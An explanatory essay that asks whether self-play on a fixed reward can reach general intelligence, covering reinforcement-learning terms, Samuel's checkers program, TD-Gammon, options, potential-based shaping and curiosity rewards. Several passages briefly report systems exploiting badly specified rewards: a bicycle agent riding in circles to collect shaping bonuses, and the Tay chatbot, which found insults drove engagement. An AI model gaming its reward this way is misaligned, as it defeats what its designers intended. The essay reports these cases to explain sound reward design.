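# Whether self-play on a fixed external reward can scale to general intelligence

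## The question and the terms it needs

Self-play trains a program with copies or earlier versions of itself as its opponents or partners. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way. It began with the rules and random moves, and reached superhuman strength by learning to maximize a score that its designers had fixed beforehand: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

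Researchers disagree about whether this recipe can scale to general intelligence, meaning roughly the all-round competence that people have. Some think it mostly needs more computing power and a wider range of tasks. Others think the fixed score is the obstacle. People choose goals, make up rules of thumb, and drop both when they stop being useful. A program that only learns to raise a given score would seem unable to do this.

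Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) was an early public statement of the doubt. An algorithm needs an objective function, a formula for what it should seek. The rules of a game supply one, but real situations are less straightforward. A self-driving car's objective, for example, would have to cover prompt delivery, obedience to every law and the value of human life under uncertainty. The article compared writing such an objective to wording a wish for a genie. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI versus AI* in 2017, where he said that language understanding and robotics lacked a clear objective function. Language later turned out to have a usable fixed objective, predicting the next word, though training on it is not self-play.

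Quanta Magazine also reported an observation by Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, that the successes all came from settings a computer can simulate perfectly. Screwing the cap on a bottle has an obvious test of success, but a robot still needs practice with real bottles because simulations miss the details of touch. Better simulators would help with this difficulty, but not with tasks where nobody can say what counts as winning.

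### The terms, in one game of chess

Suppose a chess player with the white pieces gives up a pawn mid-game to gain control of the centre of the board. Reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error from a numerical signal, has standard terms for describing this player. Most of them come from Sutton and Barto's textbook, and the relevant chapter is *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018).

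The player is an *agent*. At each step the agent receives a number, the *reward*. In chess the natural reward is zero on every move until the game ends, and then +1, 0 or −1. The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come. Counting from step t to the last step T, it is

G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T

In chess, every term but the last is zero, so the return is the result of the game. When a task has no natural end, designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The return is then G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …, which is finite as long as the rewards are bounded.

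A *policy* is the agent's way of choosing an action in each situation, here a move in each position. A *value function* gives the return that the agent can expect from a position if it goes on playing by its policy:

v(s) = E[G_t | S_t = s]

Suppose that after giving up the pawn White wins 60 per cent of the time, draws 30 per cent and loses 10 per cent. The value of the position is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the value before the move was 0.4, giving up the pawn was a good idea, even though White received no reward for it. Sutton and Barto explain in their opening chapter, *Introduction*, that an agent chooses actions by value, which is only a prediction of reward.

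The *loss* is the number that training reduces. Suppose a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, estimates the value of each position. One simple loss is the squared error (z − v)², where v is the estimate and z is the final result. If the network estimated 0.5 and White won (z = 1), the loss is 0.25. If White lost (z = −1), it is 2.25. Training changes the adjustable numbers so that the loss falls over many games. The loss measures the network's error in estimating the result, whereas the reward scores the result itself. The designers choose both formulas before training starts.

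Both formulas rely on an *external criterion*, a test of success set outside the learner. In chess, the criterion is winning under the rules. Self-play keeps the criterion fixed while the difficulty keeps changing, because each trick the program learns is immediately available to its opponent.

Controlling the centre is a *sub-goal* because White pursues it to help with something else. A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake. Sutton and Barto warn designers against rewarding sub-goals such as capturing pieces, because the agent might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The reward should specify what the designers want, and the learner should work out how to get it. AlphaZero had no specific reward for trading pawns for a better position, but a member of its team described to MIT Technology Review a game in which it gave up four in a row this way while its opponent,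 the conventional chess program Stockfish, rated itself as winning.

### The argument in premises

With these terms the argument against fixed objectives looks like this:

1. Training pushes down a loss whose formula the designers chose in advance.
2. The loss measures success by an external criterion, such as winning under the rules.
3. People set sub-goals and rules of thumb for themselves and revise them as they go.
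4. General intelligence requires this ability.
5. Therefore training on a fixed loss falls short of general intelligence.

Several authors have defended versions of this view. Goertzel, in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), wrote that a person's goals emerge and shift as part of mental growth. People do take on goals that others propose, such as passing an exam, but they do so because the goal fits their lives at the time. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) argues more bluntly that the goals of current AI systems exist only as prompts, reward functions or task specifications from outside, and that the systems cannot adjust or abandon them.

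Premise 1 needs a small correction for recent systems. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that a learning algorithm needs its objective as an explicit mathematical function, but that developers train general-purpose models in several stages, each with a different objective. Designers keep the loss fixed within a stage but may change it between stages, partly because they can't express everything they want in one formula.

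Premise 3 also makes people sound more flexible than they are. In a review of research on human goals, *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) point out that people often resist switching goals. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that this stubbornness has uses, such as shielding a goal from interference. The premise holds if it means only that people can revise their goals, but not if it means that they do so whenever revision would benefit them.

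The larger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Premises 1 and 2 describe the training, while premises 3 and 4 describe an ability the finished system should have. All four could be true, and training on a fixed loss could still produce a system with that ability. The argument needs the further premise that *a system trained on a fixed loss cannot come to set and revise goals of its own*. Most of the disagreement is about this unstated premise.

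### Why a fixed loss does not mean fixed goals

Training uses the loss to adjust the policy. Once training stops, even a fixed policy can switch sub-goals from move to move, because the position is one of its inputs. It can play for the centre in one position, attack the enemy king in another and play for a draw in a third. If the system also has a memory, its sub-goals can depend on what happened earlier in the game.

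Living things suggest that the gap can be much wider. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes two-level systems in which a slow outer loss, such as death or reproductive fitness, trains a faster inner learner that uses its own signals. Evolution has always selected humans for reproductive success, yet people have taken up chess, monasticism and stamp collecting. In the discussion under *Response to Blake Richards* (2022), Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues that human brains also contain loss functions, laid down by genetically hard-coded circuitry. That circuitry cannot straightforwardly refer to an idea like a rich and fulfilling life for one's children, yet people come to want that.

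I would be wrong to conclude from this that the loss hardly matters.

 

The same post gives the counterexample. If its reward were reversed, a learner like AlphaZero would master suicide chess, in which the object is to lose, with the same skill. The loss therefore strongly influences what a system ends up doing. The case from evolution shows only that we cannot generally infer fixed goals from a fixed loss. Evolution had a vast amount of time and a rich world to work with, and a particular training run may have neither.

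Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, defends the linking premise most directly. An organism constantly builds and repairs itself, so it has one goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive, and its other goals develop from that one. An algorithm has no such goal. Its instructions, data and target function all come from somebody else, so on Jaeger's account it always acts on that person's behalf. A goal of external origin could still change a good deal afterwards, so Jaeger adds that algorithms operate in a "small world" where everything is already well defined, leaving no room for new ways of framing a problem. Chess is a small world in this sense. It is much less obvious whether a system that deals with open-ended text or physical objects also operates in one.

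Sutton and Barto count reward as external to the agent even when the agent's own body computes it, because the agent must not be able to alter it at will. By that convention hunger is an external reward, and a person and AlphaZero both learn from external rewards, so the argument has to distinguish them in some other way. Sutton and Barto also treat the reward as defining the agent's goal. Molinaro and Collins reverse this relation for people, describing reward as a signal of how well the agent is doing at its current goal. Losing a queen in chess is then a setback for someone who wants to win, but a small success for someone who wants to let a child win.

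### Expression, learning and choice

The argument runs together three questions that can have different answers.

The question of *expression* is whether a fixed reward can state the goal at all. It can for winning at chess. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" makes the general claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. The question tests premise 2, since a loss can measure success only if someone can supply a measure. A goal can be possible to state but hard to state correctly. Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay, which Quanta Magazine used as a warning, had the clear objective of engaging people on Twitter. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos said it discovered that the best way to do so was to "spew out racist insults", and it was offline within a day. The objective was easy to express but was a poor statement of what Microsoft wanted.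 The same article mentions a more hopeful case, the online game Foldit, which turns protein folding into a contest by scoring the stability of each structure.

*Learning* is the question of whether a system can find good behaviour from a reward once someone has stated it. A reward of +1 for checkmate fully expresses the goal of chess but gives no hint that the centre of the board matters. The learner has to discover useful sub-goals from results that arrive dozens of moves later. The learning question therefore tests the linking premise as it applies to sub-goals. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes the optimistic hypothesis that maximising reward is enough to produce most of the abilities that belong to intelligence. A sceptic can accept the reward hypothesis and still reject this one, because a reward can express a goal perfectly even if no practical amount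 of training would achieve it.

The remaining term is *choice*, whether the agent can choose its own goals. Halfway through the game, White might notice that the child across the board is close to tears and decide that winning no longer matters. A better estimate of the position's value would not lead to that decision, since value in this game means expected result. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) divide the problem into three parts. A general AI would need a suitable measure of success for the task, a way to pick worthwhile tasks out of many irrelevant ones, and some basis for calling anything worthwhile. They think the last of these presupposes an ability to want something.

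Choice tests both premise 4 and the linking premise as it applies to final goals. Premise 4 has some support that doesn't depend on any view about wanting. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) suggests that even foolish or unachievable goals help people to think, because the structure of a goal guides the search for ideas and plans. If that is right, a system that never sets itself a strange goal may miss ideas that it would need elsewhere. This wouldn't show that the system needs final goals of its own, since it could adopt strange sub-goals to serve a goal that somebody gave it.

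### What counts as general intelligence

Whether premise 4 is true depends partly on how general intelligence is defined. Jaeger uses a list of seven characteristics, including autonomously defining and adjusting goals, which makes premise 4 true by definition. But under this definition, a system could do every job better than any person and still not qualify if its goals came from outside.

Other definitions, by contrast, are based on performance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and explicitly emphasises measurable performance over autonomous pursuit of goals. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured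 with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Under these definitions, premise 4 becomes an empirical claim about whether a system could do the work, or pass the tests, without setting goals. The tests may bias the answer slightly, because a test with an answer key is a task with a given score.

Other definitions are based on learning. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions by whether a system must do tasks straight away or be able to learn them, and they prefer to measure how fast it adapts to something new. They doubt that people are general at all, and remark that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time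 and information, and leaves open whether this depends on intrinsic motivation, the drive to explore without outside reward.

From here on, general intelligence means competence across tasks a system was not trained for, including tasks that come with no given score. Discover magazine once illustrated such tasks with the question of how a person wins in poetry. Another example is composing a chess problem that solvers will find beautiful. The person requesting it supplies no formula for beauty, so the composer has to choose an aim, try it, and perhaps choose another. The definition therefore includes a modest part of premise 4, the setting of sub-goals within a task. It leaves open whether a generally intelligent system must also be able to decide for itself that chess problems are worth composing.

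## 1959 to 1999: learning from a final score, and the first formal sub-goals

By 1955 Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers. Checkers has a clear external criterion, since a player who cannot move loses. But the result comes only at the end, and no computer could look that far ahead from the middle of a game. Samuel's program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), therefore scored positions by something it could measure during the game.

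The program usually looked at least three moves ahead and scored each position it reached using a weighted sum of features, such as which side had more pieces and which had more freedom to move. It then worked backwards from these positions, assuming that it would choose the highest score on its own turns and its opponent would choose the lowest. This produced a "backed-up" score for the current position, which should be more accurate than a direct score because it took several moves of play into account.

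Samuel trained the program on the difference between the score it had stored for its previous position and the backed-up score of the present one, which it compared after each move. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the program shifted weight towards the features that had counted in its favour. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the textbook that most of the terms above come from, later called this the earliest and best-known use of a *temporal-difference* method, one that learns from the difference between successive predictions.

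Samuel also had the program play itself. One copy, Alpha, changed its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. After three losses, as a rule, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, because small changes were probably no longer improving its play.

So the result of a game decided which weights survived, but the move-by-move learning only made earlier scores agree with later ones. A program could make its scores agree perfectly by counting the squares on the board, which gives the same number for every position, and learn nothing about checkers. Samuel pointed this out in a footnote and prevented it by fixing the piece-advantage term himself, so that the program could not alter it. He thought that any activity suitable for this kind of learning needed such an "intermediate goal", whose bearing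 on the final goal the experimenter already knew.

In a first series of 28 self-play games, the program went from extremely poor play to what people described as better than average, but it still had odd gaps, such as being unable to win with two kings against one in a double corner. With 8 to 10 hours of machine time, it could learn to play better than Samuel. His 1967 follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported a much stronger program that still could not outplay checkers masters.

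Besides piece advantage, the program used 16 features at a time, which it chose from a list of 38 that Samuel had written. He conceded that the program should perhaps invent its own features, but he had found no satisfactory way to make it do this.

### Learning from the result itself

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, learned from the final result of each game, without a hand-fixed intermediate goal. In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces around a board, and a player who lands on an opponent's lone piece sends it back to the start. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains that the program was scored only on which side won and whether it won a "gammon", which counts double. A neural network estimated the chances of these outcomes from each position and chose the moves for both sides, always taking the move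 with the best expected result.

After each move, the program changed the network's weights w by this rule:

w_{t+1} − w_t = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) Σ_{k=1}^{t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w Y_k

Y_t is the network's estimate at step t, and α is a small number that sets the size of each weight change. The bracketed term is the temporal difference, the change in the estimate after one more move. The gradient ∇_w Y_k gives the direction to adjust each weight to raise the estimate for position k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result z replaces Y_{t+1}. This ties all the estimates to the rules of backgammon, so counting squares would no longer work.

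Suppose a game passes through positions A, B and C before White wins. For simplicity, the program stores a separate estimate of White's chance of winning for each position, with all three starting at 0.5 and α = 0.1. The moves from A to B and from B to C don't change the estimates, because they are equal. The win then produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

- With λ = 0, only C changes, to 0.55. In the next game through the same positions B moves slightly towards C, and in the third game A moves slightly towards B.
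- With λ = 0.5, the first game already raises C by 0.05, B by 0.025 and A by 0.0125.
- With λ = 1, all three rise by 0.05. The rule then amounts to comparing every estimate with the final result.

Setting λ below 1 can help even though the final result is what matters. Suppose White reaches a position that has led to wins in hundreds of games and then loses to a freak roll. Comparing the earlier positions with the final result would lower their estimates because of bad luck, whereas comparing them with the next estimate would not. Sutton argued that temporal-difference methods make better use of experience for this sort of reason, and that they need less storage.

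The method worked surprisingly well. The first games, with random weights, lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, against 50 to 60 between people. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Tesauro then gave the network Neurogammon's hand-made features as extra inputs. These stronger versions came close to the best human players:

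| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result for TD-Gammon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Three top players, two of them former world champions | 51 | −13 points |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 points |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie, a former world champion | 40 | −1 point |

Self-play was only partly responsible for this, since the program also had the hand-made features and, in version 2.0, a short search. But it found things that experts had missed. For 30 years, nearly all experts with an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had moved a single piece to a spot where the opponent might hit it. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two rearmost pieces instead, and within a few years almost every tournament player did so.

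Tesauro never rewarded the network for hitting pieces or building blockades, but it learned to do both within a few thousand games because they helped it win. It also learned that holding a certain point near home is valuable early on, as a block and a landing spot, but becomes a liability once a player's other pieces are home. So a fixed final score can produce something like sub-goals that change with the situation. These were preferences between positions, however, and the network had no mechanism for following a plan over several moves.

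Tesauro also gave reasons why backgammon suits this kind of learning. The dice push the players into varied positions, whereas self-play in checkers and Go had sometimes settled into a narrow, bad style that only worked against itself. Small changes in a backgammon position usually make small changes in the chance of winning. And the game always ends with a winner, even when both sides move at random, so every game provides a result to learn from.

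### Why a distant reward is hard to find

In many tasks, mistakes matter more. For example, an agent might have to choose correctly between left and right 20 times in a row to receive a reward, with any error sending it back to the start.

Let E_n be the average number of steps that an agent choosing at random needs to get n in a row. It must first get n − 1 in a row and then take one more step. Half the time it has now finished, and half the time it must start again. Therefore

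E_n = E_{n−1} + 1 + ½E_n, which gives E_n = 2E_{n−1} + 2.

Since E_1 = 2, the solution is E_n = 2^{n+1} − 2. For 20 choices the average is 2^21 − 2 = 2,097,150 steps.

Temporal-difference learning does not shorten this wait. If the estimates all start equal, every difference is zero until the first reward, so the rule changes nothing. A high λ would spread the credit along the whole chain, but only after the agent's first success.

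With a checkpoint after every five choices, an error returns the agent only to the last checkpoint. Each stretch takes 2^6 − 2 = 62 steps on average, so the four stretches take 4 × 62 = 248, about 8,500 times fewer than without checkpoints. The average number of steps grows exponentially with the length of a stretch, but only in proportion to the number of stretches.

These checkpoints make the task itself easier, which a designer often can't do, but a signal can be nearly as good. Suppose errors still send the agent all the way back, but it receives a signal after each five correct choices and remembers the choices that earned it. It then has to discover only five choices at a time and can repeat the earlier ones. On average it fails 31 times on each stretch before it succeeds, so the repeats add 31 × (5 + 10 + 15) = 930 steps, bringing the total to 1,178, still a tiny fraction of two million.

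In 1999, researchers described two ways to give an agent sub-goals like these without replacing its final reward. A designer can give the agent longer actions to choose from, or add small rewards along the way.

### Options: a stretch of behaviour as a single choice

A person who decides to travel to another city does not plan each muscle movement. They choose between flying and driving, then perhaps between a taxi and a lift from a friend. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, brought this kind of choice into reinforcement learning. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent whose actions move it from state to state.) They defined an *option* as a course of action with three parts:

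- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy π, which selects actions while the option is running;
- a termination condition β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

An option for opening a door might be available wherever there is a door, have the agent reach for the knob and turn it, and stop once the door is open. An ordinary action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between long and short options in the same way.

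To plan with an option o, the agent needs a model of what happens if it starts o in state s. One half of the model, r_s^o, is the discounted reward that the agent can expect along the way. The other half covers where the option ends and how long it takes:

p_{ss′}^o = Σ_k γ^k · Pr(o ends in s′ after k steps)

If an option always takes five steps and γ = 0.9, the value of its destination counts for 0.9^5, or about 0.59 of its full amount. The agent then calculates the value of each state from the values at the places where its options end:

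V(s) ← max_o [ r_s^o + Σ_{s′} p_{ss′}^o V(s′) ]

It repeats this for all states until the values settle. With one-step options only, this is the standard planning method of reinforcement learning.

Sutton and colleagues tested planning with options on a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, in which a third of moves went in the wrong direction. They supplied eight options, two per room, each leading to one of the room's doorways. With the goal in a doorway, planning by single moves spread accurate values outwards by one square per round, while planning with the options covered the whole map in two rounds.

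They then moved the goal to the middle of a room. The doorway options alone could not reach it, because they always stopped at doorways. With single moves added, the values spread slowly for the first two rounds, then reached a doorway and spread room by room. By the fourth round they were close to correct everywhere. With single moves alone, the values would by then have reached only the squares within three steps of the goal.

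An agent can stop an option before it finishes. At each step it can compare the value of continuing, Q(s, o), with the value of stopping and choosing again, V(s), and switch if V(s) is higher. Sutton and colleagues proved that interrupting options this way never lowers the expected return. The agent therefore uses its fixed score to decide when to drop a sub-goal that has stopped being useful, which is one of the things critics of fixed objectives say a program with a fixed score cannot do.

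Options do not raise the best return an agent can achieve, since single actions could eventually do just as well. Adding too many options can also slow planning, because the agent has more to consider at each step.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewarding an agent for partial progress, known as *reward shaping*, is simpler than designing options, but it can go wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), their first experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning the reward whenever it headed towards the goal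 and losing nothing when it headed away.

Klassen's lecture slides on the mathematics of shaping give a version with small numbers. A bicycle moves along a row of states towards a goal with a reward of 100, and each move before that has a reward of −1. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now has a reward of 2 and a move back has a reward of −1, so going forward and back again gives a total of 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever collects more reward than one that goes to the goal.

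The remedy is to charge for the way back. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. For a move from s to s′, add the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Discount these bonuses like any other reward and add them up over a path s_0, s_1, s_2, …:

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

The term γΦ(s_1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. After T steps the sum is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. If it goes on forever, γ^T shrinks towards zero. Either way, with G for the original return and G′ for the return including bonuses,

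G′ = G − Φ(s_0)

The agent cannot change the state it starts from, so it loses the same amount whatever it does. The same holds from every later state. If Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s, the bonuses change it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the best action remains the best. The same subtraction applies under any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

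In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row give the same bonus of 3 for moving forward but take 3 away for moving back. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved this theorem and a converse in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The converse is that any other change to the rewards, except rescaling them, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A bonus of another form may do no harm in a particular task, but nobody can guarantee this without knowing more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) worked out the full set of changes that preserve the best policies when the task is given.

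The 20-choice chain can have a bonus of this kind. Let the potential Φ be the number of five-choice stretches the agent has completed since it last started, with no discounting and Φ = 0 at the end. The agent receives 1 for each of the first three stretches. It loses everything it has received if it makes an error, and loses 3 when it finishes the chain. The bonuses on a full run add up to zero, but the early signals they provide cut the number of steps from two million to about a thousand.

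### Where the sub-goals came from

In most of this work, someone who knew the task supplied the sub-goals. Samuel wrote the list of features. Sutton and colleagues chose the doorways, which are obvious to anyone looking at a map of the rooms. They also showed that an agent could learn the doorway options itself, given a value of 1 for reaching the right doorway and 0 for leaving the room elsewhere, but they explicitly did not address where sub-goals come from.

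The shaping theorem doesn't help with this question, because it holds for every potential, good or bad. A misleading potential leaves the best policy unchanged but can send the learner in the wrong direction for a long time. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to a goal, and the potential rose with each flag. Whoever wrote that potential already knew that the flags mattered. Klassen also notes that the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, because it makes the best attainable return from every state zero and learning easy, but that function is what the learner is trying to find.

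Better learning methods can reduce the need for such help. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) notes that about 20 years after the circling bicycle, Le, Chung and colleagues trained a single agent to balance and steer to the target without shaping. TD-Gammon had already learned useful sub-goals from wins and losses alone, in a game where every match produced a winner.

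A fixed final reward is therefore compatible with sub-goals, including ones that the agent takes up and later abandons. Learning can produce these sub-goals when the reward comes often enough, but when it is as rare as in the chain, they have to come from another source, such as a designer who knows the task or a second signal inside the agent. Researchers had begun to try one such signal, a reward for curiosity, in 1991. Sutton returned to the question of where sub-goals come from in the 2020s, with designs in which the learner creates its own.

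## 1991 to 2011: rewards for curiosity, learned rewards and search without an objective

In the 20-choice chain, an agent that acts at random takes about two million steps to reach its first reward. Until then, an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes for itself, can guide it. An obvious candidate is a reward for learning how the world works.

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described an agent with two main parts. A *world model* predicts what the agent will observe next, given what it observes now and what it does. A controller chooses the actions. In the simplest design, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, the controller's reward is the size of the model's error:

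r_t = |predicted observation − actual observation|

The agent therefore looks for situations that its model predicts badly. Visiting them gives the model examples to learn from, so the errors shrink, the reward fades and the agent moves on. Schmidhuber called this last stage boredom.

The design fails when part of the world is random. Nobody can predict the next picture on a television tuned to static, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by adding a television to a simulated maze and an action that changed its channel at random. The television drastically slowed the agents' learning, although some eventually reached the maze's reward consistently.

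An agent can also get stuck on things that are predictable in principle. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, imagined a robot that keeps running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce. The laws of mechanics determine the bounce, but the robot would need exact knowledge of its own body and the wall to calculate it.

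### Rewarding progress instead of error

Schmidhuber's solution was to reward the agent when its predictions improve. Suppose a robot can watch static, roll a ball or stack blocks, and that its prediction errors change with practice like this:

| Activity | At first | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching static | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Rolling a ball | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
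| Stacking blocks | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

A robot rewarded for error watches static forever, because its error on static, 0.70, is the highest in the table and never falls. If the robot is rewarded for progress instead, it gets nothing from static. If it can estimate how much it will learn from each activity, it starts with the ball, which earns it 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 in the first three rounds. A fourth round would earn only 0.025, so the robot switches to the blocks, where a round earns 0.04.

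The reward formula stays the same, but the activity it favours changes as the robot learns. Without discounting, the rewards for the ball add up to the first error minus the last, because the errors in between cancel, much as intermediate terms do in shaping bonuses. So the robot is in effect working towards one fixed result, an accurate model of what it can learn about, and this is why it moves from one activity to another.

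Schmidhuber tested the idea in an artificial world with 100 states, some of which responded predictably and some at random. With curiosity, the model's error on the predictable responses fell up to 10 times faster than with random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve.

Progress is harder to measure than it appears from the table. Schmidhuber compared the error on a single experience just before and just after the model learned from it, and Oudeyer and colleagues objected that chance can easily distort such a comparison. Averaging recent errors helps, but only if they come from the same kind of activity. If a robot turned from static to the ball, its error would drop from 0.70 to 0.40 even though it had learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues warned that a robot rewarded for such drops would keep jumping between activities.

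The robot therefore sorts its experiences into regions of similar situations. When a region contains too many experiences, the program splits it in two so that the outcomes within each part are as alike as possible. Each region has its own predictor and a list of that predictor's errors. Progress in a region is the average error 15 predictions ago minus the average error now, with each average covering about 25 predictions. The robot usually chooses the action whose region has shown the most progress, but occasionally acts at random.

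In their first experiment, a simulated robot on two wheels had to predict its distance from a toy that reacted to the pitch of the robot's sounds. In one range of pitches, the toy jumped to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. In another, the toy stood still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. In the remaining range, the toy moved at random. Nobody told the robot which pitches mattered or in what order to study them. After about 250 steps of trying everything, it concentrated on calling the toy to it. Once it could predict the result, it moved on to driving around the stationary toy, and it rarely chose pitches in the random range. It learned the driving task about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

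Rewards for progress are still fragile, however. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared several curiosity rewards on a grid of 900 squares. Squares in one half always showed the same picture, while squares in the other half showed a new random picture on every visit. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for prediction error had spent nearly all its time with the random pictures, and its model's error on the predictable half was 7.11. Schmidhuber's one-step measure of progress reduced this error to 2.94, but an agent that wandered at random reached 2.35. Random wandering works well on an open grid, where nothing blocks the way to the predictable half.

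Bhaskara and Wang's own reward gave 1.86. They started from the total improvement on everything the agent had seen. When they added this up over all of training, the intermediate errors cancelled, so the reward for each visit became the error at the time minus the error that would remain at the end. Nobody knows that final error in advance, so a second network estimates it. For a random picture, the two errors are about equal, so the reward is close to zero.

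Other recent work, including *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), also rewards improvement, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) describes learning progress as an abstract target that all existing formulas only approximate.

### Choosing a reward to suit the learner

A designer who wants a robot to fetch things may not care whether it understands bouncing balls. Curiosity is useful to this designer only if it makes the robot better at fetching. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) turned this into a precise problem by separating what the designer wants from the reward the agent receives.

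The designer scores an agent's whole life with a fitness function F. The agent never sees F. It learns from an internal reward R, which the designer picks from a set of candidates. Let h be the history of an agent that spends its life learning from R in an environment drawn at random from some collection. The *optimal reward* is the one that gives the highest expected fitness:

R* = argmax_R E[F(h)]

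It may seem obvious that R* should simply be F. Singh and colleagues showed by simulation that it often isn't.

In one of their simulated worlds, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The food and water positions vary between environments but stay fixed during a life. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, so a successful agent has to travel back and forth between food and water.

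Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, and when hungry it thus gets 0.04 more reward if it is not thirsty. Every reward that beat the best one based only on food penalized thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. With a much larger penalty, the agent spent so much time avoiding thirst that it ate too little. A reward of 1 for eating and 0 for everything else, the most direct translation of F, did very badly.

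Another of their worlds produced something like curiosity. Food was inside closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it just as the box opened. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did then could raise its fitness. The best reward still favoured opening boxes. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and began eating as soon as food appeared, while agents with a food-based reward still had to learn how boxes worked.

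### Why a different reward helps a limited agent

An agent with unlimited planning and a correct model of its world would not need a reward for drinking, since it could work out that water leads to food. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested whether internal rewards help by making up for an agent's limits.

They simulated a bird searching for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designer's reward was 1 for each worm. The bird could see the worm but could only plan a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm was further away than that, all the bird's options looked equally good and it moved at random. The longest trip required eight steps.

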